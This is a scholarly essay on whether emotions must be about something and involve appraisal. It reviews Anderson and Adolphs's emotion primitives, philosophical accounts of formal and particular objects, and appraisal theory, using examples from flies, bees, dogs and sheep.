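# Do Emotions Need an Object? Directedness and Appraisal as Criteria for Emotion in Animals and Trained Networks

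## What are the emotion primitives, and what do they leave out?

An emotion, such as fear, anger or joy, is a fairly brief state, triggered by an event or memory, that changes behaviour, body and thinking together. A mood, such as irritability or gloom, usually lasts longer, is less intense and seems to be about nothing in particular. A drive, such as hunger or thirst, is a motivational state that responds to a bodily need. People seldom confuse the three in everyday life, but they are harder to tell apart in animals, because much of what scientists can measure (how strongly an animal reacts, how long the reaction lasts, whether it approaches or retreats) looks similar in all three.

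Many philosophers hold that an emotion is always about something, as when a person fears a bear. They call this property intentionality, or more plainly, *object-directedness*. In psychology, appraisal theorists hold that an emotion depends on *appraisal*, a conscious or unconscious evaluation of how a situation bears on the subject's needs, goals and ability to cope. The two claims are often made together, but a mental state can have one property without the other. A belief about tomorrow's weather is about something but need not involve appraisal. A person who appraises a series of small setbacks as they happen can end up in a gloomy mood that isn't about any of them. So a researcher who finds one of these properties in an animal still has to look for the other.

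A fruit fly that starts to run when a shadow passes overhead, and keeps running after the shadow has gone, may be afraid of something or only agitated. In the dialogue *What is An Emotion?* (2019), the physicist Leonard Mlodinow described a similar case, in which a woman sees a threatening figure on a dark street and walks fast for several minutes afterwards, and a fly does much the same after a threat. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs answered that both exhibit fear, though the woman's fear takes in far more information and she can report it. Lisa Feldman Barrett, also a neuroscientist, answered that observers infer the fear, and that using one word for both cases creates "false confidence" that research on the fly will explain the woman. Neither answer distinguishes being afraid of something from being agitated in general. The woman is afraid of the figure in the street, but the fly's fast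 walking could equally well come from a general agitation that has no target.

### A list for animals that cannot talk

Adolphs's answer rests on earlier work with the biologist David Anderson. In *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (2014), they looked for signs of emotion that a researcher could check in any species. Charles Darwin had tried something similar in 1872. He thought even insects expressed anger, terror, jealousy and love by stridulation (rubbing body parts together to make a sound), but he offered no criterion beyond his own intuition.

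Anderson and Adolphs argue that verbal report is currently the only way to assess feelings, so a science that equates emotions with feelings can study emotions only in humans. Similarities to humans let researchers include some other animals. A mouse needs its amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, to freeze when threatened, and humans need theirs to experience fear, so it is reasonable to count the mouse's freezing as emotional behaviour. But this comparison fails for a fly, which has no amygdala, and for the Martians that Anderson and Adolphs imagine, who presumably wouldn't have one either. The two researchers therefore drop labels such as "fear" and ask whether an animal has internal states with the features that all emotions share.

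Anderson and Adolphs treat an emotion as a *central state*, an internal brain state that stimuli or memories trigger and that causes several behavioural and bodily effects in parallel. Other theorists dispute this order of causes. William James argued in 1884 that the feeling of fear follows from running away, and many present-day psychologists treat the running, the racing heart and the feeling as parts of the emotion. Anderson and Adolphs hold that the emotion causes all of these, including feelings in animals that have them. They allow for feedback, since running and a racing heart are stimuli that can alter the state. Part of the appeal of their view is that experimenters can hope to switch such a cause on and off.

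Adolphs later restated the case with the philosopher Daniel Andler in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018). They point out that a science built on feelings excludes human infants and people with aphasia (who have lost the use of language), as well as animals. They do not deny that feelings matter, but set them aside for the time being, as vision researchers did with the experience of seeing. They also accept that a robot could in principle have emotions, because they identify an emotion by its causes and effects, whatever material it runs on.

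### The four primitives

Anderson and Adolphs call the shared features *emotion primitives*, and they name four.

*Scalability* means that the state comes in degrees and that behaviour changes with the degree. The animal may do more of the same, or it may change tactics. For example, an octopus that has been relying on camouflage will squirt ink and jet away as the threat comes closer.

*Valence* means that the state is positive or negative. Flies can't report whether they like what is happening, so the operational test looks for pairs of opposite behaviours, following Darwin's principle that opposite emotions produce opposite behaviours (antithesis). Approach and withdrawal are the simplest pair. In another, a courting male fly holds one wing out horizontally and vibrates it to make a song, while a male threatening a rival raises both wings nearly upright. The authors admit that opposite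 behaviours match opposite valences only loosely. In humans, for example, fear widens the eyes and disgust narrows them, yet both are negative.

*Persistence* means the state outlasts whatever set it off. Fruit flies exposed to repeated puffs of air keep walking more than usual after the puffs stop, and the signalling chemical dopamine controls how long this lasts.

*Generalization* means that a state caused by one stimulus carries over to a different situation and changes the response to something else. After experimenters shook honeybees vigorously, the bees responded more pessimistically to an ambiguous odour. Anderson and Adolphs also include "fan in", where many different stimuli can lead to the same state, and "fan out", where one state has many effects, including changes in movement, hormones, heart rate and attention.

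The list is mainly useful for ruling out reflexes. A knee jerk is over almost at once, responds to one kind of stimulus and produces one movement. The shadow is one of the original examples. An insect's response to it might be a mere reflex, or it might involve a lasting internal state that affects later decisions, and the generalization criterion would help to tell which. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since run the experiment on fruit flies and found a scaled and persistent response.

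Researchers differ on how many of the four primitives an animal must show. Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, class the proposal as a prescriptive definition, which stipulates what a researcher will count as emotion, rather than a descriptive one, which records how people use the word. On their reading, a species has a capacity for emotion in this broad sense if it shows all four primitives. Anderson and Adolphs are more lenient, and suggest looking for behaviour with "some or all" of the core properties as a starting point.

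### Telling a central state from its effects

Behaviour with the right features suggests a central emotion state but does not prove that one exists. A fly that runs fast and abandons its food might have a separate mechanism for each response, with no common state behind them. Anderson and Adolphs therefore propose an "acid test": if there is a central state, perturbing it should change several of its outputs together.

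Their model is the fruit fly's circadian clock, which keeps the body's daily rhythms. Its core is a small set of proteins that regulate one another's production in a loop. When geneticists altered the genes for components of this loop, many rhythms in behaviour and physiology changed together in period or amplitude. Altering a single output of the clock changed only that output, so researchers could distinguish the clock from the rhythms it controls.

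Some candidates for emotion behave in the same way. In mammals, stimulating or damaging one part of the amygdala shifts the behavioural, bodily and hormonal signs of fear together. In fruit flies, activating or silencing a small cluster of neurons shifts several distinct aggressive behaviours in the same direction. These neurons appear to act by releasing the signalling molecule tachykinin.

The test is a good way to determine whether a set of effects has a common cause, but it cannot show that the cause is an emotion. The circadian clock passes the test, for example, though nobody considers it an emotion. Identifying the cause as an emotion therefore depends on the four primitives.

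### Anxiety and hunger on the list of examples

None of the four primitives requires a state to be about anything. An emotion state must have a trigger, but it need not be about that trigger. A bad night can make someone irritable all day without the irritability being about the night. Anderson and Adolphs also count stimuli from inside the body as triggers, so an empty stomach counts as one. They come closest to describing an object when they illustrate valence with movement towards or away from a particular thing. But a roundworm crawling towards an odour also moves towards a particular thing, and the target of a movement does not settle whether the state behind it has an object.

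Their examples show how broadly the list applies. To illustrate persistence in humans, they cite anxiety and depression, which can last a very long time and affect experience, thought and behaviour throughout. Some anxiety has an obvious object, such as an exam, but long-lasting, pervasive anxiety or depression is closer to what most people would call a mood or a mood disorder. To illustrate how emotion states alter the way sensory signals are processed, they cite hunger. In a hungry fly, certain neurons release more dopamine onto the cells that taste sugar, and the fly responds to sugar more readily. They note that hunger is sometimes called a "homeostatic emotion" but do not say whether they agree.

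Hunger fits the four primitives fairly well. It grows with the time since the last meal, it lasts, it is unpleasant, and it changes how an animal responds to many things. One of Paul and Mendl's examples of scalability is a food-deprived rat that presses a lever faster to get food.

The four primitives do not help anyone tell an emotion from a drive, though they seem fair as an account of where emotions came from. Anderson and Adolphs were looking for building blocks, and they think it likely that the features evolved separately to serve several functions before brains combined them into emotions, which would explain why hunger has the same features. But Adolphs and Andler themselves treat this failing as serious in theories that start from feelings, and their objection also applies to the primitives. They argue that hunger and pain are also pleasant or unpleasant and also motivate behaviour,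 so feeling alone gives no principled way to distinguish them from emotions.

Moods are a problem for the generalization criterion in particular. Under the 2014 criterion, a state has a better claim to be an emotion if it carries over to unrelated things, but this is also how one would recognise irritability, as opposed to anger at somebody. The shaken bees meet the criterion because their pessimism extends to odours that had no connection with the shaking, as it also would if they were in a bad mood.

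### Where appraisal comes in

Anderson and Adolphs discuss appraisal in a separate box on psychological theories. They describe it as a continuing evaluation of a stimulus in its context, made through a sequence of checks. They agree with appraisal theorists that an emotion coordinates effects in behaviour, body and brain, but they see those effects as consequences of the emotion, while appraisal theorists see them as part of it. They take no stand on whether an emotion requires a prior evaluation, and none of the primitives tests for one.

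Other definitions give appraisal different roles. Baciadonna and colleagues define emotions as states triggered by the appraisal of a stimulus that bears on the individual's goals, needs and well-being. *The Influences of Emotion on Learning and Memory* reproduces a consensus definition, drawn from a review of 92 earlier ones, that lists appraisals among the processes an emotion generates. Appraisal can thus be a trigger, a part or a product of an emotion, depending on the definition. Only a definition that makes appraisal the trigger would let a researcher exclude a state because no evaluation led to it.

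Two other definitions that Paul and Mendl review involve more assessment of what a thing is worth to the animal than the primitives do. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls defines emotions as states elicited by rewards and punishers, which he limits to things that an animal will learn a new, arbitrary action to obtain or avoid. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine tie emotion to the still more demanding ability to relearn what a particular reward is worth and act on the new value. Both definitions admit fewer species than the primitives do, and when Paul and Mendl wrote, rats were the only animals in which researchers had shown the ability that Dickinson and Balleine describe.

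### The later lists

Adolphs has revised the list several times since 2014, so it matters which version one criticises. *The Neuroscience of Emotion*, which he and Anderson published in 2018, keeps the original four features and adds three: global coordination (the state engages the whole organism), automaticity and social communication. Neither appraisal nor an object is among the seven. Baciadonna and colleagues use the same seven to review the evidence on insects. This is odd, because they define emotions as always triggered by appraisal and name the object-directed nature of emotions as one of four core questions in the field. An insect could satisfy all seven features without anyone having checked for either property.

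The list in Adolphs and Andler, from the same year as the book, is different. According to the philosopher Andrea Scarantino's summary in a published comment, emotions on this list vary in intensity, have a valence, last for seconds to minutes, can arise from different stimuli and lead to different responses, engage the whole organism, interrupt other activity but can still be regulated, and can communicate through their expressions. The list also requires an appraisal of the stimulus, so the complaint that appraisal is missing does not apply to it.

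Adolphs and Andler include appraisal in their list, but give it a weaker role than an appraisal theorist would want. They think it premature to base a theory of emotion on appraisal or any other single feature. They expect an emotion to have most of the features on the list but not necessarily all, so a state that involved no appraisal could still qualify. In their reply to commentators, they argue that relevance, which appraisal theories rely on, cannot by itself distinguish emotions from other mental states, because every adaptation is relevant to survival in some way. They suggest that appraisal theory could explain which kinds of relevance matter for emotion.

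Scarantino doubts that one list can fit all emotions. Some are intense and short, occur across many species and start from a primitive appraisal that only matches a pattern. Others are milder, last longer, occur only in humans and depend on appraisals that need language. If he is right, a fly could easily meet an appraisal requirement for the first kind of emotion but could not meet it for the second.

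This list, at least as Scarantino reports it, still does not include having an object, although Adolphs and Andler discuss aboutness in another context. They argue that brain recordings alone cannot reveal what the brain's information is about, and that one has to look at the outside world to find out. They borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a sunburn and a chemical burn may be identical as states of the skin, but only the one caused by the sun is sunburn. This is a good reason to study an animal's surroundings and history before classifying its states. But sunburn is not about the sun, and the example does not make having an object a condition for being an emotion. Adolphs and Andler also list spontaneous moods among their unclear cases. Such moods may lack some of the features on the list, and they doubt whether to call them emotions.

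Adolphs (2026) adds the object in a newer, explicitly provisional list, published that September in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* and taken from a book due out in 2027. One entry is a "pushmi-pullyou" representation, a term from the philosophy of mind for a representation of both a situation and the actions to take. The situation here is the one that causes the emotion, which Adolphs equates with what the emotion is about. He also draws the boundaries that the 2014 paper left open. In his account, hunger, thirst and pain differ from emotions because they are not about a stimulus in the environment, and moods differ because they are not phasic, meaning that they do not come in distinct episodes. He therefore uses the object to exclude drives and duration to exclude moods, where many philosophers would have used the object for both.

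The revision also affects how to interpret the bees' pessimism. Adolphs mentions it again among the many wider effects of emotion on memory, attention and decisions, but he now thinks such effects often come from a mood or some other affective state rather than an emotion proper. That weakens this sort of carry-over as evidence of emotion in bees or flies. It is less clear what evidence should replace it. Adolphs discusses the order in which priority over other behaviour, valence, generalization, scalability and persistence evolved, but he does not say when a representation of the object first appeared or how an experimenter would recognise one in an insect.

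## What does it mean for an emotion to be about something?

Adolphs's 2026 list equates what an emotion is about with the situation that causes it. Philosophers often distinguish an emotion's cause from its object, and they also distinguish several meanings of "object". Suppose a dog is afraid of a vacuum cleaner. When its owner brings the machine out and switches it on, the dog barks, backs away and watches from behind the sofa. All these distinctions apply to the dog, some more easily than others.

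### Particular and formal objects

In 1963 the philosopher Anthony Kenny took up a medieval distinction between two kinds of object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) describes the *particular object* as what the emotion is about, here the vacuum cleaner, and the *formal object* as the property the subject implicitly ascribes to it by having the emotion. If the dog fears the vacuum cleaner in the morning and fireworks at night, the particular object has changed, but the formal object is still danger because both emotions are fear.

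Philosophers often take their list of formal objects from the psychologist Richard Lazarus: a slight for anger, a loss for sadness, a failure to live up to one's ideals for shame. The entries are disputable, because accepting one means accepting that the emotion always ascribes that property.

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa divided particular objects further in 1987. A *target* is a specific entity, real or imaginary, so Mary, Bangkok and Homer Simpson are all possible targets of love. A *propositional object* is a fact or state of affairs. Some emotions have only one of the two. A man may be angry that his life has turned out badly without being angry at anybody. In *Emotion*, Pitcher describes a person on a swaying bridge who is afraid of falling into the gorge. That fear is clearly about something, but not about any individual thing, person or animal.

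The vacuum cleaner is the target of the dog's fear, and a target alone is enough to give the fear a particular object. It is much harder to determine whether the fear also has a propositional object, such as that the machine will bite the dog.

Danger is always danger to somebody, and the philosopher Bennett Helm calls what is at stake for them the *focus* of the emotion. Ratcliffe (2019), in *Emotional Intentionality*, illustrates this with a charging bull. The bull is the target and threat is the formal object. The focus is the person's life and bodily integrity, which the person values and without which the bull would not be a threat. The dog's focus is presumably its own safety. Ratcliffe writes about human experience, but he thinks some of his points would apply to other organisms if restated in terms of the organism's goals and what stands out to it.

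### Cause and object

Someone who hears a rumour that an elephant has escaped from the zoo may be afraid of the elephant. The rumour caused the fear, but the person isn't afraid of the rumour. Something similar can happen to the dog if its owner keeps the vacuum cleaner in a cupboard with a squeaky door. The squeak sends the dog behind the sofa, and yet what it fears is presumably the machine. (A dog with enough bad experiences might come to fear the squeak itself, and it cannot tell anyone which it is.)

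Drugs can also cause feelings that are not about the drug. In *Gut Reactions*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz describes a 1924 experiment in which Gregorio Marañón injected people with adrenaline without telling them what to expect. Those who had been thinking about an event such as the death of a loved one reported feeling as if they had the matching emotion, in this case sadness. The adrenaline helped cause the feeling, but if the feeling was about anything, it was about the death.

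The object of an emotion need not exist. A child can be afraid of a monster under the bed. The monster cannot cause the fear because it does not exist, but the child's thought of it can. So the object of an emotion is not always its cause, though in most everyday cases, such as fear of a roaring vacuum cleaner, the same thing is both.

### What the object explains

Philosophers care about the objects of emotions partly because emotions can be right or wrong about things. An emotion is *fitting* if its particular object has the property that the emotion ascribes to it. The dog's fear of the vacuum cleaner is unfitting, because an ordinary vacuum cleaner isn't dangerous to a dog. Nobody would call an itch fitting or unfitting. Fittingness requires both kinds of object, a thing and a property that the thing has or lacks, which is one reason why moods are a difficult case.

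People can also justify their emotions, whereas they can only explain a pain in the lower back. An angry man can point to the other person's insulting tone, because anger ascribes a slight and an insulting tone is one. A dog cannot offer reasons, but someone else can offer them on its behalf. If an old vacuum cleaner once gave the dog an electric shock, its fear of the new one would be justified, but still unfitting because the new one is harmless.

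An emotion's objects also help explain behaviour. We can expect the dog to protect itself because the formal object of its fear is danger. Since the particular object is the vacuum cleaner, we can also expect the dog to back away from the machine, not from the lamp beside it, and to move when the machine moves.

Some philosophers deny that emotions have objects of their own. They think fear is a bare unpleasant feeling that only seems to be about the ice on the pavement because a thought about the ice comes with it. Another argument against objects draws on experiments in social psychology. Scarantino and de Sousa, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, find the first view unpersuasive because most researchers' introspection goes against it. But introspection is little help with a dog, and the dog's behavior doesn't settle the question either. It would run away from a vacuum cleaner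 even if its fear were a bare feeling and only its perception were about the vacuum cleaner.

### Does an object require a judgement?

Deigh (1994), in *Cognitivism in the Theory of Emotions*, reconstructs the most influential argument that emotions must involve judgements if they have objects, an argument also made by Kenny. Each kind of emotion restricts what its object can be. The object of fear must threaten harm, and the object of pity must have suffered a misfortune. But the emotion depends on whether the subject believes the object meets this restriction, rather than on whether it does. People do not fear a dangerous man if they have no idea that he is dangerous, and they do fear a harmless snake if they believe it is venomous. In a Sherlock Holmes story, passers-by pity a disfigured beggar who is really a well-off man in disguise. Kenny therefore concludes that to have an emotion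 is, at least in part, to believe that its object has the relevant property.

Several philosophers went further and identified emotions with evaluative judgements. On a common reading of Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum, being angry with someone just is judging that the person has wronged you. This view easily explains why emotions are about things, since judgements always are. It also provides a way to tell one emotion from another.

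Deigh objects that Kenny is too quick to infer that an emotion with an object must involve a belief about that object. A cat can stare at you only if you are visible, but it need not believe that you are visible. A dog can relish a bone only if the bone is pleasing to it, but it need not believe that the bone is pleasing. Staring and relishing therefore have objects, and restrict what those objects can be, without requiring a belief. Kenny's examples make belief seem necessary because in each one the subject is mistaken about what a thing is like. Belief is usually the best explanation of such a mistake, but most cases of fear don't involve one.

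A defender of judgements could answer that danger, unlike visibility, is an evaluative property, and perhaps a creature can only see something as bad for it by judging that it is bad. Antelopes seem to do this, since they sense the danger when a lion approaches. Deigh replies that sensing a property is different from having a concept of it. Many people can hear sharps and flats without any concept of a half step in a scale. Having the concept would mean being able to apply it to things in thought, as part of a wider system of beliefs. He also doubts that the antelope senses danger at all, because it would not run from a live grenade. It responds to a narrow range of sights, sounds and smells that natural selection and life in the wild have fixed.

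In his own account, primitive fear is a response to what is scary, and scariness, unlike danger, can be directly a matter of how a thing looks and sounds. This fits the vacuum cleaner well, because the machine is loud and lunges at the dog but isn't dangerous. A problem with the account is that if the dog's fear only ascribes scariness, the dog has made no mistake, because the vacuum cleaner *is* scary. Prinz similarly argues that if fear represented whatever scares us, it could never be in error.

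The objection from animals has persuaded many people. Tappolet (2025), in *Foundations of Emotion* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science), counts it as the main problem for judgement theories, because mice, sparrows and infants seem to feel fear and it is far from clear that they have a concept of danger. Nussbaum replies that the judgements need no language and amount to accepting how the world seems. Scarantino has complained that if "judgement" covers that much, the claim that emotions are judgements becomes trivially true. I think the objection from animals is strong for dogs and babies, but it assumes that the creatures have emotions, which is in dispute for fruit flies.

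### Directedness without concepts

If emotions are modeled on perception, they can have objects without requiring concepts. A dog can see a ball without having a concept of a ball, so perhaps it can experience a vacuum cleaner as dangerous without a concept of danger. Tappolet defends a view of this kind. The view can also explain why a visitor might judge a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon to be safe and still fear it, just as a pencil in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Critics reply that emotions depend on earlier information in a way that seeing does not, because a person must see a bear, or at least believe it is nearby, before fearing it.

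Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni locate the evaluation in the attitude. In their account, the dog perceives only a vacuum cleaner, and its felt readiness to protect itself amounts to taking the machine to be dangerous. Tappolet doubts that readiness to act is specific enough to count as taking something to be dangerous. A person might keep a dog at a distance out of fear, but also out of disgust at a slimy dog or pity for a fragile one.

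Neither proposal explains how a brain state comes to represent danger. Prinz takes his explanation from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A state carries information about whatever reliably causes it, as smoke carries information about fire. But smoke does not represent fire, because smoke cannot misrepresent anything. If dry ice also produces smoke, then smoke just carries information about fire or dry ice. To represent something, a state must also have the function of detecting it, which it gets from evolution or learning. If someone who learned the concept "dog" from dogs applies it to a wolf at dusk, that is an error because the concept's function is to detect dogs. Philosophers call this approach *teleosemantics* because it explains what a state means by its function.

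The standard objection is that a frog snaps at flies but also at small pellets, so the state that triggers its tongue could represent flies, insects, food or small dark things in the air. Prinz rules out pellets because there were none when the frog's detector evolved. He rules out food in general because crawling insects probably set off a different detector. He prefers flies to dark specks because the frog eats what it catches, and specks in general are not reliably edible. He admits that some vagueness may be unavoidable, "especially within frog psychology". The same vagueness would affect any attempt to say exactly what a simpler animal's state represents.

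Prinz applies the theory to emotions, which he calls *embodied appraisals*. He agrees with James that an emotion is a perception of changes in the body. When the dog hears the vacuum cleaner roar, its heart races and its muscles tense, and its fear is the perception of those changes. But keeping track of its own heartbeat has no obvious survival value, whereas keeping track of danger does, and only danger gives an animal reason to run away. Prinz concludes that the function of fear is to detect danger, which it does by way of the body, just as people detect dogs by their fur and barking without knowing anything about the dog genome. The dog needs no concepts for this. Its fear can also be mistaken, as human sadness is when alcohol or music brings it on and nothing has been lost.

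The evidence for the bodily half of the theory is disputed. The review of *Gut Reactions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts Lazarus's themes as plausible formal objects but finds no compelling evidence that emotions are embodied appraisals. In *The Double Intentionality of Emotional Experience*, Cochrane describes a driver who swerves to avoid an oncoming car and only afterwards notices his cold sweat and pounding heart. Cochrane argues that the driver was afraid while swerving, and would have been even if he could not feel his body at all. Teleosemantics could survive this objection, because any internal state with the right history could have the function of detecting danger, whether or not it works through the body.

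A bigger difficulty for this report is that Prinz thinks emotions represent only their formal objects, not particular ones. In his view, the dog's fear represents danger, and a separate perception represents the vacuum cleaner. The fear is about the vacuum cleaner only in the sense that the vacuum cleaner caused it. He points out that a grieving person can keep thinking about a death after the sadness has passed, and can stay sad after the thoughts have stopped. This shows that the thought and the sadness are separable. But if an emotion were about whatever caused it, the dog's fear would be about the squeaky cupboard door. Prinz could answer that the squeak reminds the dog of the vacuum cleaner and the fear attaches itself to that thought, but then he would have to explain what "attaches" means.

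### How definitions lose the object

Deonna and Scherer (2010), in *The Case of the Disappearing Intentional Object*, argue that emotion theorists have repeatedly left the object out of their accounts, some by accident and some on purpose. James did so by accident. If an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes, then either it has no object or its object is the body, so a frightened dog is afraid of nothing or of its own heartbeat. James did think, however, that perceiving some exciting object causes the bodily changes. Deigh points out that C. D. Broad, who counted the thought of the object as part of the emotion, differed from James mainly in what he called "the emotion".

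Stanley Schachter also left out the object of emotion by accident. In 1962 he and Jerome Singer gave people adrenaline and then either an insulting questionnaire or the company of someone acting silly. They concluded that the same bodily arousal becomes anger or happiness depending on how the person interprets it. The object gets lost because the person is interpreting their own arousal. The experiment is also weaker than its fame suggests. Prinz notes that people in both groups reported feeling happy, and that several attempts to replicate the results failed.

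The other two disappearances of the object are more deliberate. According to Deonna and Scherer, the philosopher Paul Griffiths plays down the objects of emotions because he thinks they do not qualify as intentional. Constructionists, who hold that the mind assembles emotions from more general ingredients, seem to them determined to deny that the object is central to why emotions occur, and they single out Barrett. They complain that all this has produced fruitless debate and added little to the understanding of emotion as a way of coping with events that matter to an organism. Scherer has his own position to defend, since he defines an emotion as a response to an event that the organism has evaluated as relevant to its major concerns.

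The charge of omitting the object applies to the emotion primitives that Anderson and Adolphs proposed in 2014, since none of them requires one. Their omission is more like James's than Barrett's, because they do not argue against objects and they keep a triggering stimulus, as James keeps an exciting object. They could also add an object more easily than James could, because he identified emotions with feelings that seem to have the wrong object, whereas they identify emotions with central states, which could have any object or none. Adolphs's 2026 list does add an object, but it treats the emotion's cause as its object, so the squeaky door is a problem for it too.

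### Three strengths of the criterion

"Emotions must be about something" can therefore mean three things of increasing strength.

The weakest requirement is *having a cause*. The dog's state meets it if the vacuum cleaner, or the squeak, set it off, but a knee jerk meets it too. A central state has a trigger by definition, so this requirement adds nothing to the 2014 account.

A stronger requirement is *having a formal object only*. The dog's state must have the function of detecting danger, so that it is mistaken when there is no danger, but it need not single out the vacuum cleaner. Prinz claims no more than this for emotions themselves. A general alarm that made the dog wary of everything in the house could meet this requirement if evolution or learning had set it up to respond to danger.

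The strongest version is *having a particular object*. The dog's fear must be about the vacuum cleaner, not just about danger in general or whatever set the fear off. Cochrane accepts this version, which is closest to what people ordinarily mean when they say a dog is afraid *of* something. A state that meets it will usually have a formal object too. The fear Deigh attributes to the antelope may be an exception, because it is about the lion but doesn't ascribe danger to it.

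## What is appraisal, and do animals do it?

A dog that fears a vacuum cleaner treats it as dangerous, and philosophers disagree about what that involves. Appraisal theorists, most of them psychologists, study what an individual has to evaluate about a situation to become afraid rather than angry or bored, a question that is easier to test.

Magda Arnold proposed appraisal theory in 1960, and Richard Lazarus developed it from 1966. According to Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues in *Appraisal theories of emotion*, the theory was meant to explain how the same event can lead to different emotions in different people, or in the same person on different occasions. News that an office is closing may horrify one employee and delight another, who was about to resign and will now get severance pay. The news is the same, so the difference must come from how it bears on what each employee wants. In the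 1980s several theorists, including Klaus Scherer, worked out which evaluations should lead to which emotions and began to test their predictions.

Moors and colleagues use the word "concerns" for everything an event can help or hinder, including a person's needs, attachments, values and current goals. In most versions of appraisal theory, people evaluate whether an event matters to their concerns, whether it helps or hinders them, how certain it is, who or what caused it, and how well they can cope with it. In *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, Moors adds that a person must also detect in some way that an event matters to them or is beyond their control, a condition that is important for research on animals. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed is not afraid until he presses the pedal and finds that they don't work.

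### One break-in, two emotions

In Scherer's version, a person evaluates a situation through a sequence of checks in four groups. *Animals’ emotions* (Veissier, Boissy and colleagues, 2009) sets out the checks in order before applying them to sheep. Suppose a woman at home one evening hears glass break and finds a man climbing in through the kitchen window.

She begins with *relevance*. The noise was sudden, the man is unfamiliar, and she could not have predicted that he would be there. The sight of him is unpleasant and bears on her goal of staying safe.

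She then assesses the *implications*. She estimates how likely he is to hurt her or steal something, and she registers that she did not expect to find him in her kitchen.

Then she assesses her *coping potential*, meaning what the situation allows and what she can do. The man is large, she is alone, and her phone is upstairs.

Finally, she compares her possible responses with *standards*, her own and those of the people around her. In this case, she probably wouldn't think less of herself for running away, and others probably wouldn't expect her to do something else.

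Most people in her position would be afraid. Now suppose the man, the window and the noise are the same, but her two brothers, who play rugby, are in the next room. The checks for relevance give the same results, but she can now cope, so she is likely to be furious and shout at him to get out. In Scherer's scheme, as Veissier and colleagues summarise it, rage arises in much the same situations as fear, except that the person judges that they can control what is happening. Lazarus similarly predicted fear when an event matters, goes against the person's goals and is hard to cope with.

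The contrast is imperfect because the brothers change one of the implications as well as her ability to cope, by making it less likely that the man will hurt her. Also, the predictions that Veissier and colleagues reproduce from Scherer's group leave the value for control open for fear and assign very low control to despair, so they do not tie fear to a lack of control. This causes a problem when the sheep researchers name the emotions they think they have found.

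### Which checks can run without language?

Appraisal theorists generally allow for two or three ways of arriving at an evaluation, and not all of them require deliberate reasoning. A person can work out an evaluation on the spot from rules and information. A stimulus can also bring back an evaluation stored from earlier experience, as when a burnt child sees a stove. Some theorists, including Scherer, add unlearned connections between a sensation, an unpleasant feeling and a movement. Moors and colleagues give the example of the ground shaking underfoot, which makes the muscles contract.

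Veissier and colleagues assign the checks to these levels. Suddenness needs only automatic, unlearned processing. Familiarity, predictability, fit with expectations and control need memory and learned associations. The check against standards probably needs concepts. On this division, an animal without language could carry out every check except possibly the last. Not all theorists accept this division. Scherer and Howard Leventhal suggested in 1987 that any check could run at any level, while others think the simplest mechanisms can run only simple checks, such as novelty and pleasantness.

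Studies of human infants give some support to the idea that appraisal checks develop one at a time. According to Moors and colleagues, newborns already evaluate whether something is pleasant, but evaluations that depend on expectations seem to require a cognitive change at around nine months. Infants first show general distress, which divides into sadness and anger once they can tell who or what caused an event.

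### Does appraisal cause the emotion or belong to it?

Appraisal theorists usually treat appraisal as both part of an emotion and a cause of it. They describe an emotion as an episode with several components: appraisal, a readiness to act, changes in the body, behaviour and feeling. The appraisal drives changes in the other components, which can then affect the appraisal. When a theorist says that appraisal causes fear, they mean that one part of the fear causes the rest.

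The causal claim is also weaker than it sounds. Most appraisal theorists accept that appraisal isn't always necessary, because something else can occasionally set off the other components. Moors's examples are direct brain stimulation and imitation of other people. Appraisal isn't sufficient either, since someone who evaluates an event as irrelevant will have no emotion about it. Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony have dropped the causal claim and treat appraisal as part of the content of the feeling. Moors finds this puzzling, because it is hard to see how the features of a situation could become part of a feeling without some mental process.

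Theorists also disagree about what happens after the checks. For Lazarus, the results combine into a pattern, such as danger or loss, which determines the emotion, and the emotion then produces bodily changes and behaviour. For Scherer, each result shapes part of the response directly, and "fear" and "anger" are names for combinations that happen to be common. Lazarus's view fits well with the central state that Anderson and Adolphs look for, a single cause with many effects. If Scherer is right, there may be no such state, only several evaluations with their own effects. But his view makes research on animals easier in one respect, because an experimenter can change the result of one check and see which responses change without first deciding whether the animal is afraid.

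### Three objections and a large review

In 1980 the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that affect comes before the mental operations supposed to produce it. People seem to like or dislike things before they have worked out what those things are. If so, appraisal happens too late to cause affect. Kappas (2006) replies that Zajonc's article led many readers to misunderstand appraisal, and his title lists the properties they overlooked: *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*. Moors and colleagues likewise say that appraisal is often fast, unconscious and hard to control.

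This answers Zajonc, but if an inborn link between a shaking floor and tense muscles counts as appraisal, so do a great many simple reactions, and we learn very little about an animal by finding that it appraises. An animal's response to suddenness is therefore weak evidence for anything interesting, and a response that depends on what the animal remembers, expects or can do is better.

Another complaint is that researchers usually find out how people appraised an event by asking them. Yeo and Ong (2024) published a list of studies with their review, *Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions*. Most of these studies pair one set of rating scales for appraisals with another for emotions, and in many cases the researchers wrote both sets themselves. Some participants had to think of a time when they felt angry. Somebody who remembers being angry may well conclude that another person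 was to blame, because people normally take anger to involve blame. Their answers would then reflect what they know about the word "anger" and not what happened at the time. The usual remedy, which a few of the listed studies used, is to manipulate the appraisal instead of asking about it. Researchers who work with animals have to do this.

The third complaint is that the theory is circular. Many appraisal theorists count an episode as an emotion only if it includes an appraisal that something matters to a central concern, so it is hardly a discovery for them that emotions involve such appraisals. Moors acknowledges the problem. Researchers can't observe an appraisal directly and have to infer it from responses, and theorists disagree about which responses are emotional. Most theorists also allow that emotions can occur without appraisal, so such a case would not refute them. Moors suggests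 testing narrower predictions, for example that an event that blocks a goal will activate the muscle that draws the eyebrows together. Such a prediction could prove false under any definition of "emotion".

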